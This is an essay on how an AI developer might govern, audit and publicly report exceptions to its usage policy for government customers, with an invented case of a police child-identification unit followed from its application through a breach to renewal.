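The formula treats all exceptions the same, whether they cover 30 analysts or an army. A low renewal rate isn't a goal in itself, because it could mean that the committee is ending useful work. If the rate is above 90%, someone should check a sample of the renewals.

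### Indicators and how they mislead

The approval rate is as uninformative about exceptions as it is about export licences. From 1979 to 2012 the surveillance court turned down 11 of about 34,000 applications, which critics took as proof that it approved everything. Its presiding judge replied that during three months of 2013 the court's questions had led to substantive changes in about 24% of applications. The approval rate didn't reflect those changes, though they don't show that the court refused enough applications. A developer should therefore record what changed between the customer's first draft and the approved text. But if the committee's reputation comes to depend on such changes, account managers can encourage customers to ask for too much so that the committee has something to cut.

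Requests that never reach a decision can also distort the figures. Commerce rejected over 19,000 of the more than 106,000 requests for tariff exclusions through November 2019 before deciding them, because the information was wrong or incomplete. A developer could keep its refusal rate low by returning awkward requests as "incomplete". More withdrawals could mean customers expect a strict committee, or that sales staff are discouraging requests that would look bad in the statistics. Comparing years is risky if the rules have changed. Federal Register's *Revisions of the Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariff Exclusions Process* (2023) listed five interim rules that set up or revised the tariff exclusion process after March 2018.

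Conditions dropped at renewal are a more direct sign that an exception is widening. But a drafter can keep a condition and weaken it, for instance by raising a cap from 30 users to 300, so someone has to compare the old and new texts, not just count clauses. Some conditions should be dropped, as BIS said of those it left off several licences. A customer can also offer a few worthless conditions at the start and give them up later without getting anything in return.

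The share of a customer's use that takes place under an exception shows how much of its work depends on doing what the policy forbids. A police force can lower this share by running thousands of routine translations on the same model, so the developer should also report the number of people whose data the force examined, which translations don't affect. The developer should also compare actual use with the permitted maximum. In December 2020, BIS began requiring importers to certify that they expected to use the whole quantity they requested, because unneeded requests were clogging the process. GAO found that BIS had never evaluated whether this worked. A developer can simply cut an unused allowance when the exception is renewed.

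If directors often overturn the committee's refusals, they are probably the ones really deciding on exceptions. But a year without reversals may only mean that the committee has learned not to refuse requests the directors would approve. Minutes and interviews would be better evidence of this than the number of reversals.

The share of checks completed on time depends on who sets the deadline. In 2021 GAO found that Commerce decided unopposed tariff requests in about 45 days, but under its guidance, which it had not updated since 2019, staff could have taken nearly twice as long and still been on time. A tight deadline rewards a reviewer who skims 150 sessions on the last afternoon. The indicator is more useful when the developer also reports the share of planted breaches that reviewers caught.

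Another test is harder to game. Once a year, an outsider could take a few requests that the committee refused two years earlier, change the names and dates, and resubmit them among its ordinary cases. If the committee now approves most of them, its standard has changed. The change could have a legitimate cause, such as better safeguards, but the committee would have to explain it.

### What an outside auditor needs to see

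The auditor here examines the developer, unlike the auditor who reads a customer's sessions. This auditor needs more than the approval files, which show what the committee intended but not what the engineers set up. In the tariff system, BIS approved exclusions and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) applied them at the border. GAO found that the two agencies' data disagreed for about 5% of exclusions, partly because BIS sent incomplete details and CBP had to work out the rest, including the dates on which an exclusion was valid. CBP's system also didn't switch an exclusion off when an importer reached its approved quantity. Staff did that by hand, and importers who kept claiming in the meantime avoided an estimated $32 million in duties. Most importers stayed within their limits, but the government relied on them to do so.

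An auditor of AI exceptions should be able to see:

- every request, including those that customers withdrew and those that the developer refused, returned or hasn't decided
- every version of each exception, with the reasons and votes behind it
- a list of accounts with loosened safeguards, drawn from the technical system
- the record of checks and breaches, with the evidence
- all contracts with state customers, including any that contain an any-lawful-use clause
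- every change to the usage policy, and the internal guidance on how staff should read it

The auditor should trace some exceptions from the committee's approval to the account settings, to find conditions that nobody implemented. Tracing some accounts from their settings back to an approval would reveal permissions that nobody approved. For example, only this second check would find a classifier that an engineer turned off for a general's demonstration and forgot to turn back on.

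The last two items on the list matter because a developer can eliminate exceptions without forbidding anything. If it signs an any-lawful-use clause with every agency, no agency needs an exception. A company with strict rules and 40 exceptions may restrain its customers far more than one that reports none.

### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised a different kind of outside audit when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to receive the results.

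The auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The controls concern models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways.

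Neither account of the accord mentions usage policies or permissions for particular customers, so exceptions appear to be outside the promised audits. Still, if a developer loosens a biology classifier for a government vaccine laboratory, an auditor testing that classifier may well ask why. But when a police force tracks people under an exception, the model, its classifiers and its monitoring may all be working as intended. An auditor who follows the accord's wording would then have nothing to report, even if the developer had granted the same permission to every police force in the country.

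At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year. The auditor's task is to "monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording gives no further reason to expect a review of customer permissions. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

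The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an evaluator could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a broader endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the warning applies well to exceptions, because a developer could truthfully announce a clean audit under the accord even if no outsider had reviewed any of them.

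A developer can fix this itself by extending the auditor's contract to cover exceptions and having staff with the necessary clearances do the work. It should also send the figures to the committee of directors that the accord requires, which the companies aim to have meet by 31 January 2027. If the auditor helped to design the exception procedure, the developer should hire another firm to review it.

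A government body would be a poor substitute in the United States at present. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre may still be good at testing models, but an auditor of exceptions has to judge whether a company allowed federal agencies too much, and those agencies also answer to the White House.

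### What a developer can publish

US export law already separates what the public may see from what only legislators may see. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must send Congress an unclassified report every year, with a classified annex if necessary. The report must summarise the licences approved for proscribed persons, but this requirement evidently leaves BIS room to choose flattering numbers. The fiscal 2025 summary was three sentences long. It contrasted BIS's 16 recent licences for companies on the Entity List with the previous administration's far larger total, and named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC as the main recipients of the earlier licences, but did not name any of the companies covered by the 16.

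U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) now requires BIS to report to two congressional committees each year on every application to supply certain listed companies in arms-embargoed countries. ArentFox Schiff's *Bill Requiring Commerce to Report Export License Application Information to Congress Proceeds* links the law to a perception that BIS had approved many licences for restricted companies despite the presumption of denial. For each application, the report gives the applicant, item, end user, estimated value and decision, and the date, place and result of any end-use check. These details are exempt from public disclosure, but the aggregate statistics are not. BIS must leave out of the report anything that could jeopardise an investigation.

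The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the report includes applications BIS did not approve, and that Congress could already request this information. Requiring the report every year is still an improvement, because legislators receive the information even if they don't suspect a problem.

US surveillance law is a precedent for publishing numbers about classified work. Since 2015 it has required annual public counts of the applications that the surveillance court grants, modifies and denies. The same law lets phone and internet companies report how many secret orders they receive, in bands such as 0 to 499.

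A developer could publish a yearly statement that covers classified and unclassified exceptions together. For example:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| In force on 1 January | 40 |
| Renewed | 34 |
| Refused renewal | 2 |
| Not submitted for renewal | 4 |
| New exceptions granted | 11 |
| New requests refused or withdrawn | 9 |
| In force on 31 December | 45 |

An outsider can calculate from this that the developer renewed 85% of its exceptions and would eventually have about 73 in force if it continued at the same pace. The statement should also break down exceptions by prohibition and by broad type of customer, such as police or military. It should include how many refusals the directors overturned, how many checks the developer couldn't complete, and how many state customers have contracts that override the usage policy. If a category is so small that its number would identify an agency, the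 developer can give a range or combine the category with another.

### The case against disclosure

Even a count of exceptions can reveal sensitive information. If a developer has one intelligence customer and reports its first exception for breaking into computer systems, a foreign government will know roughly what to prepare for. Publishing counts in bands after a year's delay reduces this risk, though a small developer may have to publish only a total. Details of individual cases are more sensitive, and they can leak despite secrecy rules. A lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that if the new confidential licence reports leaked, an exporter could sue, but its reputation would already have been damaged. If a police unit's method leaked, the unit could also lose a case.

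Political retaliation is harder to guard against. The Pentagon held a single question about the Venezuela operation against Anthropic, so an agency might react badly to a published count of its breaches. The government can also pressure developers through more than its own contracts. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 it effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before making them available. Security was the reported concern, but a developer that depends on such decisions will hesitate to embarrass the officials who make them. Employees and commercial customers can retaliate too, by leaving when they learn how many surveillance exceptions the company has granted.

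Publishing the figures could also encourage a developer that expects criticism for every exception to delete the prohibition or interpret it loosely, since neither adds to the count. This is a good reason to publish changes to the policy and its interpretation alongside the figures, though doing so won't remove the temptation.

These objections justify withholding names, methods and most individual cases, but they are much weaker against totals that are published on the same date every year and cover all government customers. Agencies can agree to the format in the contract, and a routine statement is less likely than a disclosure during a dispute to look like an attack on one agency. If a government forbids even the totals, the developer should say publicly that its statement excludes some customers. Otherwise readers will assume the published numbers are complete.

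## One request followed from application to renewal

The country, police unit, AI developer and all figures in this case are invented. The developer's usage policy has the same ban as Anthropic's on tracking people without their consent.

The Child Identification Unit is part of the national police of a European democracy. It holds thousands of images of unidentified abused children, many recovered from traffickers' phones. It wants a model to compare these images with online traces, such as adverts and profile pictures, and suggest who the children are and where they might be. That is tracking without consent, so the unit needs an exception. It asks for access for 40 analysts for 12 months, with about 6,000 queries a month, or roughly seven per analyst each working day.

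### The completed dossier

| Item | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Task | Match faces, clothing and rooms in seized images with online material, including the open web; a lead is a possible name, school or town |
| Why permitted uses fall short | Analysts match by hand and find nothing for two children in three |
| Legal basis | A child-protection statute; a judge approves each investigation, and only parliament can change the law |
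| The unit's record | One reprimand, in 2022, for keeping phone records too long; the data-protection regulator confirms that the unit deleted them |
| Internal approvals | A privacy assessment with its supporting tests; no waivers |
| Signed promises | From the deputy police chief and the prosecutor's office |
| Developer's tests | In 300 closed cases, the model found the right child in 174, named a wrong child in 51 and gave no lead in 75 |
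| Safeguards to loosen | The block on matching faces |
| Commercial facts | €2 million a year; the account manager earns 4% commission |

The test results probably flatter the model. Police had already solved all 300 cases, and unsolved cases tend to have fewer clues.

The developer also has to identify every rule the work would break. Anthropic bans tracking, but it also bans suggesting whom the police should investigate, which any useful lead does. An exception to the tracking rule alone would leave the unit in breach after its first successful query.

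Uploading the images would also put child abuse material on the developer's servers. Anthropic says it reports such material to the authorities when it detects it, so a developer with the same rule would report the police's evidence to the police. The unit agrees to crop the images on its own computers and upload only parts that show no abuse, such as a face, a school badge or a patterned curtain.

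### What the reviewers disagree about

The committee's former detective wants to approve the request. In early 2025, 28 specialists identified 36 victims and produced more than 380 leads in under two weeks, according to ICMEC (2025), an international child-protection organisation. ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, later put the total for three such operations at more than 450 children. Our Rescue, a campaign group, says in *Renewed Hope Victim Identification Legislation Takes Historic Leap Forward* that ICE's investigative arm had only about 20 people to identify an estimated 89,000 children.

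These figures show that specialists can find children from images, but not how many more they would find with a model. The detective also argues from precedent. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had a class exception for missing-person searches, but it also banned facial recognition, so the precedent supports only part of this request.

The former data-protection official on the committee wants to refuse because a model that can match a child's face can also match a protester's. The official points to ICE's use of Clearview AI, which searches billions of faces collected from the internet. According to Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*, that use began in 2020 with a $224,000 contract in Dallas for child-exploitation cases, and a new licence expanded access across the agency a year later. By 2025 the purpose quoted in 404 Media's *ICE Spends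 Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* was to identify people in child-exploitation cases "and assaults against law enforcement officers". Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes a prototype that could go on to research a person's background and associates.

The engineer replies that ICE bought a general search tool, whereas this developer hosts the model and can restrict what it searches. That persuades the safety researcher and the lawyer, but only after the unit gives up searching the open web, which would have let the model look for anyone who has posted a photograph. The unit warns that it will miss some children who appear only in public posts. Its analysts can still save a suspicious page under a court order and upload it, which is slower but leaves a record.

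The committee approves the amended request by 4 votes to 1, with the data-protection official dissenting. Its written reasons are short:

> We approve because a judge authorises each investigation, the regulator inspects the unit every year, and the queries run on our servers, where we can read the logs. The model named a wrong child in 51 of 300 tests, so a second analyst must confirm every lead. We would refuse the same use without a judge's order. One member dissents because the tool could find adults just as well as children, and doubts its use will stay this narrow.

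### The final wording

| Field | Term |
|---|---|
| End user | 40 named analysts of the Child Identification Unit |
| End use | Leads on the identity and location of children in seized abuse images; lifts the bans on tracking, facial recognition and suggesting whom to investigate, for this purpose only |
| Legal authority | A judge's order in a child-trafficking case, under the statute as attached |
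| People affected | Children in the images, adults who appear with them, and holders of accounts that posted the images; analysts delete results about anyone else within 48 hours |
| Data | Crops that show no abuse, and online material obtained under the order; no open-web search and no purchased data |
| Model version | The tested version only |
| Deployment | A separate account on the developer's servers; one person per query and 6,000 queries a month |
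| Duration | 12 months |
| Onward transfer | The prosecutor in the same case, after a second analyst confirms the lead |

The chair preferred six months, but the unit would then have had to apply for renewal in month four, with little to report. The monthly log check also lets the developer narrow the exception before renewal if something goes wrong.

Before each query, the analyst enters the order number and a written reason in separate fields. The FBI's experience supports this requirement. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, and the FBI may search those communications for information about Americans only under strict rules. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that about 9.4% of the searches reviewed did not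 meet the legal standard in 2021, 3.1% in 2022 and under 1% in the year from April 2024. The FBI changed several things in that period, so the written reason accounts for only part of the drop. At first staff could pick a ready-made reason from a list. Later they had to write their own, but only before opening the results, and some found ways to read the results without writing anything. The FBI now requires the reason before the search.

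The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) found that officers searching licence-plate records entered case details as free text, however they liked, which made misuse harder to spot. The order number therefore has its own field, and software checks it against a list from the court registry.

The limit of one person per query is also based on the FBI's record. From 2019 to 2021, reviewers found tens of thousands of improper searches that staff had run in batches, so one bad decision could produce many of them.

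The committee rejected five other conditions:

- A lawyer's approval for every query. The FBI requires this for searches about Americans, but it ran about 9,000 of those in a year and the unit would run 72,000. At five minutes each, approvals would take 500 hours a month. Some FBI and Justice Department staff also worry that agents no longer run searches they should.
- Twenty analysts instead of 40. Twenty people could still run 6,000 queries. A small number of accounts can also be misleading. The US Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six Clearview accounts for missing-person cases when the tool had already been operating there for months, according to Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*.
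- Keyword alerts as the main check. Los Angeles police looked for "ICE" and "immigration" in their search records and found neither, but an officer can simply use another word. The developer keeps alerts as a supplement.
- Reading every query, which would take 1,200 hours a month.
- A monthly sample of 400 queries, which the dissenting member wanted.

### The monthly sample

Two reviewers from outside the sales team read 200 random queries a month and open the court order behind each one. In a trial they caught 16 of 20 planted breaches, or 80%. The sampling formula gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one breach in a month if about 1.9% of queries, or roughly 110, break the terms. If the rate is 1%, the chance is 80% in one month and 96% over two. With a sample of 400, they would have a 95% chance in a single month at a rate of 0.9%.

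| Monthly task | Hours |
|---|---|
| 200 random queries, 12 minutes each | 40 |
| About 60 flagged queries, 20 minutes each | 20 |
| Planted breaches, questions to the unit and a report | 20 |
| Total | 80 |

That is 960 hours a year, a little over half of one full-time job. The larger sample would add 40 hours a month, and the committee preferred to take a second month to detect the rarer breaches. The developer should include the review hours in the contract price, or the reviewers will be the first expense it cuts. The FBI's internal audit office, which also checks searches about Americans, has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies.

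### Month five

In month five, six of the 200 sampled queries (3%) concern adult migrants with no connection to any trafficking case. The alerts missed them because each query carried the number of a genuine court order. The order came from an investigation into forged residence permits, but the developer had mistakenly let the alerts accept any order on the registry's list, which covered every police order in the country. The analysts had entered reasons such as "adult male, overstayed visa, identity unclear".

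Six of the 200 sampled queries were of this kind, which gives an estimate of about 180 that month, though the sample is consistent with anything from about 65 to 385. The 800 queries in the four earlier samples included none, so the practice is probably new. The developer holds the logs and can count the queries. It searches for the order number and finds 214 queries by four analysts, all within three weeks.

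The unit explains that a supervisor had agreed to help the border police with a backlog, and its lawyer adds that some of the migrants might be trafficking victims. Even if they are, the exception covers only children in seized images and adults linked to those images. Agreeing in advance on who is covered avoids a long argument. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* describes disagreements between FBI and Justice Department lawyers over basic terms, and long delays in telling the surveillance court about improper searches.

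Under the graduated response, this is an unapproved expansion. It isn't an honest error, because a supervisor organised it and four people repeated it for weeks. It isn't concealment, because the analysts gave a real order number and a true reason. If they had given a false reason, such as "child trafficking", the exception would have ended. S.T.O.P. (2026), a privacy group, found that some New York police officers searching a licence-plate database for ICE openly entered "Immigration (civil/administrative)", while others seem to have hidden such searches behind vague labels.

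The developer blocks the order number the same day and asks the registry for a list containing only child-trafficking orders. The unit's other work continues. Within the ten working days allowed, the unit lists the same 214 queries that the developer found. It also admits giving 19 names to the border police, which breaks the limit on onward transfer. It deletes the results and withdraws the names in writing.

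The unit says nobody was detained. A detention would mean reviewing the whole exception again, and the developer can't see the border police's files, so it asks the data-protection regulator to check.

The cap falls from 40 analysts to 36 for the rest of the term. The four analysts had followed an instruction, so they may return after retraining if the unit gives up four other logins. The FBI similarly suspends an employee's access after a first negligent search until the employee has retrained. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) describes the suspension as immediate for anyone involved in an incident, but the inspector general found that the FBI sometimes waives it, for example when the cause was a typing error.

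Favours of this kind are common enough that a developer should expect them. An audit of San Francisco's licence-plate system found 300 searches made for federal and out-of-state agencies, in violation of state law, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*.

### The ministry's request at renewal

The unit applies for renewal at the end of month ten. The interior ministry attaches a letter asking the developer to extend the exception to immigration enforcement. It points out that the model, the servers and the safeguards would stay the same. Six of the nine fields would change:

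| Field | Existing exception | Ministry's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| End user | 36 analysts | The analysts and 200 immigration officers |
| End use | Identify children in abuse images | Find adults who have ignored orders to leave |
| Legal authority | A judge's order for each case | The ministry's own administrative powers |
| People affected | Children and adults linked to the images | About 70,000 adults |
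| Data | Material obtained under the order | Migrants' phones and the open web |
| Onward transfer | The prosecutor | Removal teams |

The proposal also lacks the judge's order that the committee's approval depended on. The committee therefore treats the proposal as a new request with its own dossier and decides the renewal separately.

At renewal, the unit reports that it has identified 62 children, 19 of them from leads that the model produced first. It used only 31 logins. The five samples taken since the breach contained no violations in 1,000 queries, so the violation rate is probably below 0.4%. The committee also asks how the analysts spend their time, because a unit's mission can change even if its name doesn't. At ICE's investigative arm, immigration work rose by more than 1.7 million hours in fiscal 2025, and one office spent about 99% of its time on it, according to an inspector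 general's report described by News From The States. *Wyden Calls for Investigation Into Reported Diversion of Resources*, from the senator's office, cites press reports that supervisors there had steered agents away from new cases to make immigration arrests. The invented unit's timesheets show 85% of hours on child cases. The committee renews the exception for 12 months with 31 logins, again by 4 votes to 1.

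An elected government is entitled to enforce its removal orders, which is a real argument for the immigration request. But the developer is deciding only whether to supply a tool for locating tens of thousands of people, most of whom no court has connected with a crime. The committee would almost certainly refuse the request as written. No judge approves the individual searches, using the open web would make everyone searchable, and 200 officers would run far more queries than the reviewers could usefully sample. A wrong match could also lead officers to detain someone who has the right to stay.

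The refusal letter should describe a request that might succeed, such as one to find people whom a judge has named in a smuggling investigation. It can also note that the ministry may not need an exception for some of its other work, such as asylum claims.

The ministry may threaten to cancel the whole contract, including the child-identification work. If the ministry appealed to the directors, they would be under pressure because ending the contract could leave some children unidentified. They could approve the immigration request, but they would have to explain in writing why a judge's order mattered for the first exception and not for the second.

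### Three changes to the facts

If the unit worked on a classified network, the monthly sample would be the first safeguard to fail, because the developer would no longer know whether the log was complete. Reviewers with clearances could still read the dossier and vote. The FBI reports that 98.9% of its reviewed searches about Americans complied with the rules, but Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* describes a filter tool that let agents pull up Americans' communications without the FBI counting this as a search. Nobody logged, approved or audited those searches, and the Justice Department couldn't later establish whether they were proper. Reviewers can't detect missing entries by reading 200 entries from such a log. The committee should approve the request only if an auditor with a clearance can compare the log with a separate count of queries that the unit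 can't edit.

In a country without independent courts, the request would fail the review of legal authority, before anyone voted. If it went ahead, the later steps would appear to work, because the ministry could obtain an order for anyone it wanted to find. Each query would carry an order number, the order would name the right person, and the sample would show no breaches. More internal supervision wouldn't solve this, since the supervisors would answer to the same ministry. The developer might accept a much narrower use, limited to children whose images another country's police had entered in Interpol's database of child abuse material. Otherwise it should refuse, even though the children in that country need help just as much.

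If the contract allowed any lawful use, the unit would have no reason to apply for an exception. Broad permissions rule out little. Los Angeles police, for example, may search licence-plate records for criminal, civil, administrative and "non-criminal" investigations, and for "situational awareness". Under terms this broad, the 214 queries about migrants would break no rule as long as they were lawful, and the ministry could start its immigration searches without writing to the developer.
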